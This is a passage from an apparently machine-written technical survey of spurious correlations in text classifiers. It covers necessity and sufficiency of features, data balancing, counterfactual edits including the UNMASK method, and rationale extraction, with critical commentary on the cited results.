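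Gardner and colleagues still have a point about "delicious". A classifier that reads only the adjective is right 90% of the time when β₊ and β₋ are both 0.9, but only half the time if negation becomes so common that both values fall to 0.5. A classifier that also reads the verb is right in both settings, so the first classifier's errors come from ignoring the negation, not from using the adjective.

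### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues separate words like "pizza" from words like "not" using two probabilities that Pearl introduced. Take an example that contains a word and has the label y. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that its label would change if something else replaced the word:

PN = P(Y ≠ y after replacing the word | word present, Y = y)

Now take an example that lacks the word and has some other label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label y:

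PS = P(Y = y after inserting the word | word absent, Y ≠ y)

Both depend on the rest of the sentence, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. Zhou and Zhu estimate similar quantities from a classifier's output, but here Y is the true label.

A feature is irrelevant if its probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both low. The film title "Titanic" is irrelevant to sentiment, except in rare cases such as a review that says a film is as good as *Titanic*. A spurious feature is necessary if its PN is high and its PS is low. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum, and removing "not" would remove the contradiction. But the word "not" isn't sufficient for contradiction, because adding it to a neutral hypothesis usually leaves the hypothesis neutral.

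Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is also necessary, according to Joshi and colleagues. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" reduces the overlap and makes the pair neutral. Changing "the actor" to "an actor" preserves the entailment, but most random replacements break it. Overlap isn't sufficient, since "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same words as the entailed sentence but does not follow from the premise.

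In the beer review, the taste remarks have a PN and a PS of zero because changing them never changes the appearance rating. Yet a good rating is more likely, with probability 0.756, when the review praises the taste. Joshi and colleagues' claim that a feature with zero PN and PS leaves all labels equally likely therefore needs the further assumption that nothing confounds the feature and the label. For the appearance remarks, PN and PS could both be 1 or both be 8/9, depending on why one rating in ten disagrees with the remarks. The data look the same either way, so PN and PS can't be calculated from a dataset alone.

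Joshi and colleagues estimated the probability of necessity (PN) by editing sentences. They hid the feature, let a language model fill the gap with something different, and labelled the results themselves. With 20 randomly chosen examples, they got a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. That sample is large enough to separate punctuation from the other two, but too small to rank negation above overlap.

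### Problems with this definition

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, so a feature is non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context. They admit that this may make all features spurious, because context can change the effect of almost any word. They suggest treating features with a high PS as non-spurious in practice, which leaves the analyst to choose the cut-off.

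The definition doesn't mention correlation, so it can give a feature the highest possible spuriousness even when the feature is independent of the label. For example, adding a mention of a brown bottle to a beer review never produces a good appearance rating, so the bottle has a PS of zero. The definition also gives a strange result for negation in Eisenstein's grammar. A positive sentence without a negation must contain a favourable adjective, so adding "not" always makes it negative. "Not" therefore has a PS of 1 for the negative label and, if the definition is taken literally, isn't spurious there. The formula considers only sentences that aren't already negative, so it leaves out "was disappointing", which "not" would make positive.

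PN has a different weakness because it depends on what replaces the word. In the sentence about the differential, replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, but replacing it with "never" does not. Joshi and colleagues use a random replacement that fits the context. *UNMASK* instead rewrites examples to remove the negation while preserving the relation between the sentences, for instance by changing "will not grow" to "will stay flat". In an audit of 100 such edits, for negation and other features, 94 preserved the correct label. Measured with edits like these, the PN of negation words would be close to zero, which fits *UNMASK*'s description of negation as logically independent of the relation between the sentences.

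The disagreement is partly about what counts as the feature. The contradiction depends on the meaning of "not" but doesn't require that particular word, because other words can express the same meaning. Meaning-preserving edits can therefore detect reliance on the word itself. In *UNMASK*'s experiments on MNLI, removing negation words this way lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.9 points, and removing word overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. These figures are upper limits on each feature's effect, because an edit can't hold everything else fixed and often removes several features at once. When the same method was applied to film reviews, the average change was under one point for 13 groups of sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Since the edits preserved the sentiment, this result shows only that the classifier doesn't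 depend on particular sentiment words, not that it ignores sentiment words altogether.

### Testing for reliance on a necessary feature

To test whether a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, a developer can change the feature and check that the prediction stays the same. This test doesn't work for a word like "not", because a good classifier should change its answer when the word is removed. For such words, Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping the feature and varying the label. The standard test of this kind is HANS, in which every hypothesis takes all its words from the premise, but only some of the hypotheses follow from it.

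Changing the label without changing the overlap requires changing something else, and that change may cause difficulties of its own. Joshi and colleagues show this by comparing HANS with ordinary MNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. They trained two models on MNLI and measured accuracy on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow:

| Model | HANS | High-overlap MNLI |
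|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers" and the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors". Some of the errors on HANS may therefore come from difficulty with these constructions rather than reliance on overlap. The MNLI figure could still understate that reliance, since a classifier that relies on overlap only in unfamiliar sentences would produce the same results.

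Román Jaimes repeated the hypothesis-only test on SNLI with a small model and got 61.6% accuracy. He concludes that accuracy between a third and 61.6% probably reflects spurious correlations and not reasoning. This is a useful warning about benchmark scores, but a model with real understanding would also use some of the cues in the hypothesis, such as "not".

Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models would do better, because these models have seen many constructions and can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) provides some evidence for this. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 91.0% on SNLI, 88.1% on HANS and 76.0% on NAN, a test set about negation. Asking it to consider an explanation for every possible label raised the NAN score to 78.8%. Overlap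 seems to have been a minor problem for GPT-4o and negation seems to have been a larger one, although NAN may also be harder than SNLI for other reasons.

### Balancing the data and removing the feature

Developers often respond to a spurious feature by balancing the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. To test the effect of this, Joshi and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to MNLI by putting "!!" at the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of them neutral. They compared this feature with word overlap, which they consider necessary.

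For each feature, they formed a group of examples with it and a group without it, and balanced the labels within each group. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. When the feature was "!!", the model did about equally well on both groups. When the feature was overlap, a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailment, although overlap had not predicted the label during training. Recognizing a high-overlap entailment may only require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", whereas recognizing a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

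Joshi and colleagues conclude that balancing makes a classifier invariant to irrelevant features but not to necessary ones. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because they inserted the irrelevant feature, "!!", while the necessary feature, overlap, was already in the data. Sentences with and without "!!" should otherwise be alike, whereas high-overlap and low-overlap sentences differ in many ways. An irrelevant feature that occurs naturally might behave more like overlap. For example, reviews that mention Spielberg could differ in style and subject from other film reviews.

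Another approach is to remove the feature from the network's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues did this with iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and removes the direction that the classifier uses. After about 300 rounds, word overlap had become hard to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment had dropped sharply. When negation was removed, accuracy stayed stable for longer and then fell suddenly. Removing "!!" did little harm. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to combinations of features such as "not good", which is useful as a unit and is destroyed when every trace of "not" is erased.

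The *UNMASK* experiments also fit the distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. When a related method was used to remove the features *UNMASK* had identified in MNLI, mostly overlap and negation, BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points. Reweighting the training examples to make these features less predictive worked much better, raising accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% with a loss of at most 1.2 points on MNLI. On the toxic comments of CivilComments, where most of the features were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, removal raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%. However, the features there also included insults such as "idiot", which are clearly relevant to toxicity.

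Balancing might be expected to make a network forget the feature. Earlier researchers had found, to their surprise, that spurious features can become easier to detect in a network's representation after debiasing. Joshi and colleagues measured this with a compression score, which is higher when the feature is easier to read off:

| Training method | "!!" | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
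| Ordinary | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Balanced by subsampling | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Group-DRO | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Overlap and negation stayed as easy to detect as before, or became easier. This makes sense if the network needs them to recognise combinations. "!!" became harder to detect under subsampling and Group-DRO, but hardly changed under the other two methods, which give less weight to examples whose labels the spurious feature already predicts well. A network can therefore keep information about an irrelevant feature too, so finding a feature in a representation is weak evidence that the predictions depend on it.

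### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept Gardner and colleagues' argument that context can change the effect of any word, and extend it to longer phrases. Their example is a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a classifier can memorise the four phrases, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

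Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but it would also remove what the classifier needs to learn. In these four texts, as in Eisenstein's balanced grammar, the label depends on the combination of two words. If every pair were equally common with both labels, the classifier could not learn what "not" does. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that if every combination of words were balanced, up to the length of the longest text, the data would contain nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would be useful.

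Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. Readers constantly fill gaps with assumptions that are usually, though not always, true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A system without such assumptions would understand very little. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they think there is good reason to suppress the correlation.

Instead of balancing, they suggest adding examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, learning from fewer examples, and letting classifiers decline to answer. To show why declining would help, they gave RoBERTa-large the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for finding influential words each ranked "great" or "surprise" among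 the top three. One sentence can't show how common the problem is, but little discourages a classifier from guessing based on such words if it must always choose a label.

### What to do about "not"

Gardner and colleagues count any correlation between "not" and a label as an artifact. Someone who builds a test of language understanding should therefore make "not" and "delicious" each equally common with every label, and check the result with the z-test. These steps are unnecessary for someone who only wants accurate labels for ordinary reviews.

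Eisenstein's analysis implies that nobody should train a classifier to be invariant to "not", because the true label depends on it. A developer who expects the use of negation to change can balance the data until β₊ = β₋. Eisenstein notes that neither informativeness nor invariance gives a reason to balance "not" but leave "delicious" alone, although most people feel that only "delicious" is about sentiment. He suggests that the reason might come from looking at many tasks together. One might prefer each word to inform only a few labels directly, and without balancing, "not" would inform many.

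Joshi and colleagues' results support keeping "not" in the representation and adding examples in which it has an unusual effect. Such examples are rare in MNLI, and giving the existing ones more weight would teach the classifier little about constructions they don't contain. A developer could instead write new hypotheses for existing premises. For the premise about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction and "The differential will not stay small" is an entailment, so a classifier that relies only on "not" must get one of them wrong.

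## Testing and training with counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes part of a text and leaves the rest as it was. One kind is writing a new hypothesis for an existing premise. Developers add the edited texts to the training data, or run a trained classifier on them to see how its predictions change.

### Keeping the label or flipping it

A label-keeping edit changes a suspected cue but not the correct label. For example, the version of the beer review that calls the taste "thin and sour" keeps the good appearance rating. If the prediction changes, the classifier relies on the cue. A label-flipping edit changes the causal words and reverses the label. In the beer review, the beer now "pours a murky brown with no head" and the correct appearance rating is bad. If the classifier still predicts a good rating, other words are outweighing the remarks on appearance.

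Both edits can remove a spurious correlation from training data. In a thousand beer reviews, 500 praise the taste, and of those, 378 have a good appearance rating and 122 a bad one. Suppose an editor copies every review and reverses both the appearance remarks and the rating in the copy. The copies that praise the taste have 122 good ratings and 378 bad ones, so in the combined data praise for the taste goes with a good rating exactly half the time. The appearance remarks still match the rating nine times in ten, whatever the review says about taste. Weighting by P(s | y) could not achieve this when the annotator reads the text.

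Reversing the taste remarks and keeping the rating would give the same totals, but the editor would have to know that taste is the problem. A label-flipping edit only requires the editor to know what an appearance rating measures, and the edited copies also remove any correlation between the rating and price or brewing style, even if nobody has noticed it.

The benefit depends on editing the right words. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) analyses edits that change the wrong words in reviews covering both taste and smell. In the worst case, the edit perfectly reverses the wrong aspect. If three in ten of the beer edits reversed the taste remarks instead of the appearance remarks, praise for the taste would accompany a good rating 58% of the time in the combined data, and praise for the appearance only 78% of the time. The paper argues that an edit is less harmful if it overwrites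 the taste remarks with criticism of the appearance and leaves the original praise of the appearance in place. The review then contradicts itself, but it no longer contains taste remarks that could reinforce the spurious correlation.

### Texts rewritten by hand

Label-flipping edits became a standard training method with Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. For SNLI, workers revised either the hypothesis or the premise to produce each of the two other labels. The resulting datasets are known as counterfactually augmented data. According to *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper on training with this kind of data, they contain 2,440 film reviews with one revision each and 2,266 SNLI pairs with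 four revisions each.

A linear classifier trained on the original film reviews gave "horror" one of its most negative weights and "romance" one of its most positive. A revised horror review keeps the word "horror" but has the opposite label, so a classifier trained on the originals and revisions together gave such words little weight.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether this helps on other kinds of text. They compared 3,400 original reviews with an equally large mixture of originals and human revisions. They also tried four style-transfer programs, which rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. The table gives accuracy on new kinds of text for a support vector machine (SVM), which is a linear classifier here, and for BERT:

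| Model and test data | Originals only | With the best style-transfer program | With human revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Amazon | 74.5 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| SVM, Twitter | 63.1 | 62.8 | 66.8 |
| SVM, Yelp | 81.9 | 81.3 | 85.6 |
| BERT, Amazon | 80.0 | 78.4 | 83.3 |
| BERT, Twitter | 72.6 | 79.3 | 82.8 |
| BERT, Yelp | 84.3 | 84.7 | 86.6 |

Human revisions helped in every row. Style transfer beat the original data alone in only 8 of 48 comparisons across four classifiers, four programs and three test sets, although Kaushik and colleagues write that it often did. Feder and colleagues point out that automated rewriting usually doesn't start from an analysis of how the data arose. A program that makes a review negative may change the genre or the writing style along with the opinion.

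### A linear model and a test with random words

To explain these gains, Kaushik and colleagues analysed a linear version of the beer graph, in which every variable is a number and every random term follows a normal distribution. With all coefficients set to 1, it is

U = ε_U,  S = U + ε_S,  C = U + ε_C,  Y = C + ε_Y

Ordinary least squares, which chooses weights to minimise the squared error of the prediction, gives C a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0. Now suppose that the classifier sees C only with a measurement error of variance v. If the random terms all have variance 1, the weights become

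weight on C = 3 / (3 + 2v),  weight on S = v / (3 + 2v)

With v = 1, the weights on C and S are 0.6 and 0.2. As the error grows, the weight on C approaches 0 and the weight on S approaches 0.5. This is the linear version of the classifier that misreads the appearance remarks one time in ten and so predicts better when it also uses the taste remarks. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents a text imperfectly, which has a similar effect to measurement error. If S also has a measurement error of variance 1, the weight on C rises from 0.6 to 0.625 and the weight on S falls from 0.2 to 0.125.

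In this model, a label-flipping edit works like an intervention on C, which removes the arrow from U to C and so disconnects S from Y. In the anti-causal direction, the edit works like an intervention on the label, and the editor writes the text that the author would have written for the new label. This also disconnects S from Y, provided the editor holds everything else constant.

The model also suggests an experiment. If the words that people edited are like C, replacing them with random words before training should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and do worse on new kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words should reduce accuracy on the original kind of text but do less harm elsewhere, or even help. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the words of one sort:

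| Model and words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM, unedited words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, unedited words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The film columns are similar, but on Yelp the choice of words to replace matters much more. Since a review contains far more unedited words than edited ones, the amount of damaged text can't explain the difference. Only the SVM improved as hoped, and the improvement was small. The pattern was also less clear in another set of film reviews, where people had highlighted the decisive passages without rewriting them. There the SVM lost 16.9 points on Yelp when noise replaced the highlighted words and 14.6 when it replaced the rest. The predicted pattern did not appear when the words were chosen automatically, by a network's attention or by the gradient of its output.

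The inference results are harder to interpret. Replacing the words that people had marked as relevant lowered BERT's accuracy by about 20 points on SNLI and 22 to 25 on MultiNLI, while replacing other words lowered it by about 6 and 5 points. But Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten relevant words, and many of those pairs had few other words to replace. They say this selection may explain why replacing the relevant words lowered accuracy so much more, even on SNLI.

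### Swapping words for their antonyms

Hand editing is expensive, so Wang and Culotta automated it in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. Their method first finds words that are probably causal:

1. Fit a logistic regression and list the words with large weights.
2. Take a text that contains one of these words, such as "Fantastic film." Remove the word and search for a text with the opposite label whose remaining words are as similar as possible, such as "Terrible film."
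3. Keep the word if its best match has a similarity above 0.95. Wang and Culotta calculate similarity from BERT's representations of the remaining words.
4. Look up antonyms for each remaining word, and accept only those whose weight has the opposite sign.
5. Copy each training text that contains a causal word, replace all its causal words with antonyms, and reverse the label.

For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review when "interesting" replaces "boring". "Free" then occurs in both a negative and a positive text. The third step selected 32 words from the film reviews, and human annotators considered 27 of them causal. For Kindle book reviews, they considered 19 of the 23 selected words causal.

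Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on ordinary reviews and on human label-flipping edits of the same reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ordinary reviews first:

| Added training data | Films | Kindle books |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.6 / 61.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| antonym swaps, words found automatically | 74.2 / 74.4 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| antonym swaps, people choose from the high-weight words | 76.0 / 81.8 | 88.2 / 66.2 |
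| antonym swaps, people choose from the whole vocabulary | 77.3 / 85.7 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
| human edits | 81.8 / 86.9 | not available |

Without edited training data, the classifier did barely better than chance on the edited book reviews. Adding copies of reviews with causal words swapped for their antonyms helped considerably. With a list of fewer than 300 causal words, these copies worked nearly as well as more than a thousand human edits, and about 100 words would have been almost as good. However, the weight of "free" shrank only from −1.41 to −0.92, because a review gets a copy only if it contains a causal word. The previously misclassified "Really good movie" came out positive because the weight of "good" had roughly tripled and that of "movie" had moved close to zero.

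Accuracy on ordinary reviews usually fell, most severely for books with the longest word list. It did not fall with the human edits of film reviews. Edited test reviews also favour this training method, because both people and the program tend to reverse an opinion by changing a few evaluative words. Kaushik and colleagues' results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are therefore better evidence that edited data help with unfamiliar text.

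### When edited training data fail

Label-flipping edits can also teach a classifier to ignore causal words. "A clear amber with a lasting head" praises both colour and foam. If editors always change the colour and leave the foam alone, "a lasting head" appears equally often with good and bad ratings, so it looks as irrelevant as "honey and malt". *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows in a linear model that incomplete edits like these can be worse than no edits. When causal and spurious features have equal total strength, the paper calculates that this happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the causal signal. Solving its equations directly seems to give a threshold of 50%, but under either threshold a classifier can lose more than it gains.

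To test this on real edits, Joshi and He sorted the human revisions of SNLI by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words or changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The model trained on insertions reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary data. On edits that changed a negation, it reached only 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better, probably because that category includes many kinds of change. Training on more types of edit, with the number of examples held fixed, also improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

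More edited data did not solve the problem. On MultiNLI, training on edited SNLI data beat training on ordinary SNLI data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% without. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn varied causal features from ordinary examples, so a narrow set of edits adds little.

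The edits even strengthened a known spurious correlation between negation words and contradiction. Crowd workers asked to turn an entailment or neutral pair into a contradiction often added a negation, as the original SNLI workers had done, so contradictions made up an even larger share of the hypotheses with negation words than before. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, training on edited data instead of ordinary data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment.

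These failures are consistent with the improvements on film reviews. A film review usually contains several opinions, and an editor has to reverse most of them to change the label, so each revision covers many causal words. In an SNLI pair, changing "eating" to "drinking" can be enough to change the label. I therefore expect edited data to work best where the label depends on many passages, though neither group tested this directly.

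The value of edits also depends on their cost. Joshi and He cite a study of question answering in which edits were worthwhile only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and another that found the two cost about the same per example. Language models have since made edits cheap, but Ravuru and Srivastava, who developed *UNMASK* in 2026, use theirs only for testing, citing Joshi and He's results.

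### Testing for reliance: UNMASK

*UNMASK* uses label-keeping edits to find out which of a dataset's spurious cues a classifier actually relies on. For natural language inference it works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o receives batches of MultiNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each one as a line of Python code, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains "never", "not" or another word from a list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description. From 5,000 pairs, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the removal of faulty and duplicate rules.
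2. A statistical test looks for associations between cues and labels in one part of the data and repeats the test on the rest. To pass, a cue needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. The odds ratio is the odds of a label among examples with the cue, divided by the odds among examples without it. *UNMASK* then selects ten cues that combine a strong association with reasonable frequency.
3. The program examines pairs in which the cue is present but the label is not the one it suggests. If the classifier predicts the suggested label more often there than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to the next step.
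4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue and keep the label. The Python rule confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
5. The program calculates the average change in the classifier's probability for the suggested label. *UNMASK* counts the cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

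An executable rule can find a cue in the data, check that an edit has removed it, and sort examples into groups for reweighting, all without human labels. One full run of *UNMASK* costs about ten dollars in model fees, but it can't find cues, such as topic or style, that are hard to define with a simple rule.

Nine of the ten cues passed the last step on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the results were the same for three separately trained copies of each model. The three cues that only BERT used all involve absolute or negative words in the hypothesis, such as "no" after a premise that contains "there" or "is". Both models were trained on the same data, so a cue's frequency in the data does not by itself determine whether a classifier will use it.

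Neither model passed the test for the cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01. This cue, which suggests contradiction, pairs a word like "always" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. The general point is right, but this cue is poor evidence for it because the test was inconclusive. Removing the cue lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the cues that passed. The result was not significant because only 27 edited pairs were available, and they estimate that a test of that size would detect such an effect about a third of the time. The hypothesis in every pair with this cue also contains one of the negation words that BERT demonstrably uses.

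### How reliable are the edits?

Of the six label errors in the audit of 100 edits, five were among the 50 inference pairs and one among the 50 toxic comments. The inference errors were slight shifts in meaning, such as from "never" to "rarely", and a more lenient reader would accept them all.

Even small shifts in the true labels could produce effects of this size. If one contradiction in ten really became neutral, a perfect classifier's probability of contradiction would fall by up to 10 points on average, even though it used no spurious cue. The measured effect for negation words was 7.9 points. Label shifts are a less likely explanation for the cues that only BERT used, because RoBERTa's predictions hardly moved on the same edits. There is no such comparison for the other six cues.

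Edits can also leave in part of the feature they are meant to remove. In an example from the *UNMASK* paper, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The Python rule no longer detects a negation, because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that responded to negation in general might treat the two versions alike, and the test would then underestimate its reliance on negation.

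Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the opposite problem, that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. For toxic comments, they added a stricter test that removes one cue and preserves the others. Under this test, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT, while the other nine cues still did.

### A null result on sentiment

*UNMASK* confirmed none of the cues it tested on film reviews, where removing sentiment words hardly changed BERT's predictions. The tests used one trained copy of BERT for each of two datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, and the cues had average odds ratios of about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this result because sentiment words are what the task measures and so are not spurious. They present the result as a sign that the verification step works.

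It is less clear what the edits tested. An editor who removes "excellent" from a favourable review but keeps the review favourable has to express the praise another way, for example by changing "The acting is excellent" to "The acting deserves every award". Both versions contain causal words, and a classifier that reads sentiment well should rate them alike, but so would a classifier that ignored the sentence and relied on the director's name.

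The beer review shows the same ambiguity. If an editor replaces "a clear amber with a lasting head" with "a bright copper with thick foam", neither a classifier that reads only the appearance remarks nor one that reads only the taste remarks will change its prediction. The appendix to *UNMASK* therefore goes too far when it describes the correlations between sentiment words and labels as ones that "models have learned to ignore".

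Ravuru and Srivastava also found evidence that BERT does use the information in sentiment words. When they erased the directions associated with those words from its internal representation, accuracy on IMDb fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasure is imprecise and may have destroyed other information too, but a drop of about 20 points would be surprising if BERT ignored what these words express.

Words that carry the meaning of a label do not always give a null result. On toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" while keeping the comment toxic lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, even though insults are as much a part of toxicity as "excellent" is of praise. BERT probably recognised the substitute praise in the film reviews but not the subtler hostility that replaced the insults. If so, the size of the effect depends on the replacement as well as the word removed. The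 human audit did not include any sentiment edits.

Using both kinds of edit would show more than using either alone. If BERT's prediction stays the same when we replace "excellent" with other praise but reverses when we replace it with "dreadful", BERT is responding to the sentiment and not to the particular word. If neither edit changes the prediction, something else in the review is determining it, and we could test the director's name next.

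## What makes a rationale causal

Counterfactual edits test one suspected cue at a time. A developer can also build a classifier that selects a few words of the text, called its rationale, and then predicts from those words alone. For the beer review's appearance rating, a good rationale would include "clear amber" and "lasting head". If the classifier selected "honey and malt" instead, the developer would know that something was wrong.

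### An extractor and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the framework behind all the methods below. It has two neural networks. The extractor reads the whole text and produces a mask, with mᵢ = 1 if it keeps word i and mᵢ = 0 if it drops it. The predictor receives only the kept words, R, and predicts the label. The training data contain labels but no examples of good rationales, so both networks learn by minimising one cost:

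cost = prediction error + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalises every selected word, which keeps rationales short. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Selecting all of "Pours a clear amber with a lasting head" then gives a penalty of 10λ₁, for eight words and one switch. Selecting only "clear amber" and "lasting head" gives 12λ₁, for four words and four switches, so the extractor gets a lower penalty by keeping the whole sentence.

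The extractor either selects a word or doesn't, so ordinary gradients can't pass through the selection. Lei and colleagues sampled masks from the extractor's probabilities and trained it to make masks with low loss more likely. Later methods mostly use a smooth approximation of the selection instead.

For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance, compared with 80.6% for a network that used attention weights and 38.3% for a linear classifier. But Lei and colleagues had already removed most of the problem of correlated ratings when they chose the training data. In the full collection of 1.58 million beer reviews, the average correlation between two aspects' ratings is 0.635, which they expected to confuse the model. They therefore trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen because the other aspects' ratings predicted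 the target rating poorly.

### Maximum mutual information and the taste words

Apart from the limits on length and continuity, this training looks for the words that predict the label best. The maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion states the aim as

choose R to maximise I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the same for every rationale, and the lowest cross-entropy loss a predictor can reach from R is H(Y | R). Training both networks to minimise cross-entropy therefore approximates MMI.

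In the beer review, the appearance remarks carry 0.53 bits of information about the rating, the taste remarks carry 0.20 and the bottle carries none. The appearance and taste remarks together still carry 0.53 bits. If the rationale has enough room for the appearance remarks and the predictor uses them perfectly, MMI would therefore select them and gain nothing by adding the taste remarks.

This changes if the predictor misreads the appearance remarks one time in ten. Those remarks then provide only 0.32 bits, and adding the taste remarks raises the total to 0.37. If the reviewer's opinion came before the text, the taste remarks add more, raising the total from 0.53 to 0.65 bits when the predictor reads perfectly. MMI then favours a rationale that includes taste words, even if training finds the best possible solution.

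Training may also stop short of the best solution. If the extractor happens to start by selecting taste words, the predictor learns to use taste words. Switching to appearance words would then make predictions worse, because the predictor hasn't learned to use them, so the extractor keeps selecting taste words. Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that correlated features create many such local optima.

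In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) constructed a case in which the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion can't distinguish between the candidate rationales. The label is a beer's smell rating. Remarks on smell influence the rating, the rating influences the reviewer's overall verdict, and remarks on palate have no direct link to the rating. With the probabilities they chose, the smell remarks, the palate remarks and the overall verdict each predict the rating correctly 90% of the time, so all three have the same mutual information with it.

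Chang and colleagues also trained Lei and colleagues' method on 10,000 reviews with strongly correlated ratings. When it had to select 20 consecutive words for appearance, people had marked only 13.5% of them as relevant. The smaller training set and other changes might account for part of the drop from 96.3%. But Chang and colleagues' own method reached 58.0% after training on the same reviews, so correlated ratings were probably the main problem. The two methods' validation accuracies were much closer, at 77.7% and 81.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed how different the rationales were.

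### Counterfactual invariance through a rationale

Write p for the predictor and R(X) for the words that the extractor selects from text X, in their original positions. The classifier as a whole is p(R(X)), and counterfactual invariance requires

p(R(X(a))) = p(R(X(a′))) for all values a and a′ of A

Since a rationale is also meant as an explanation, it makes sense to ask for more:

R(X(a)) = R(X(a′)) for all values a and a′ of A

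In the beer review, this means that the extractor must select the same words whether the reviewer praises or criticises the taste. The prediction then stays the same because the predictor receives the same input. But the prediction can also stay the same when the selected words change. An extractor might select "clear amber" when the taste remarks are good and "lasting head" when they are bad, while the predictor gives a good rating for either phrase. The explanation then changes with the taste remarks, which have nothing to do with appearance.

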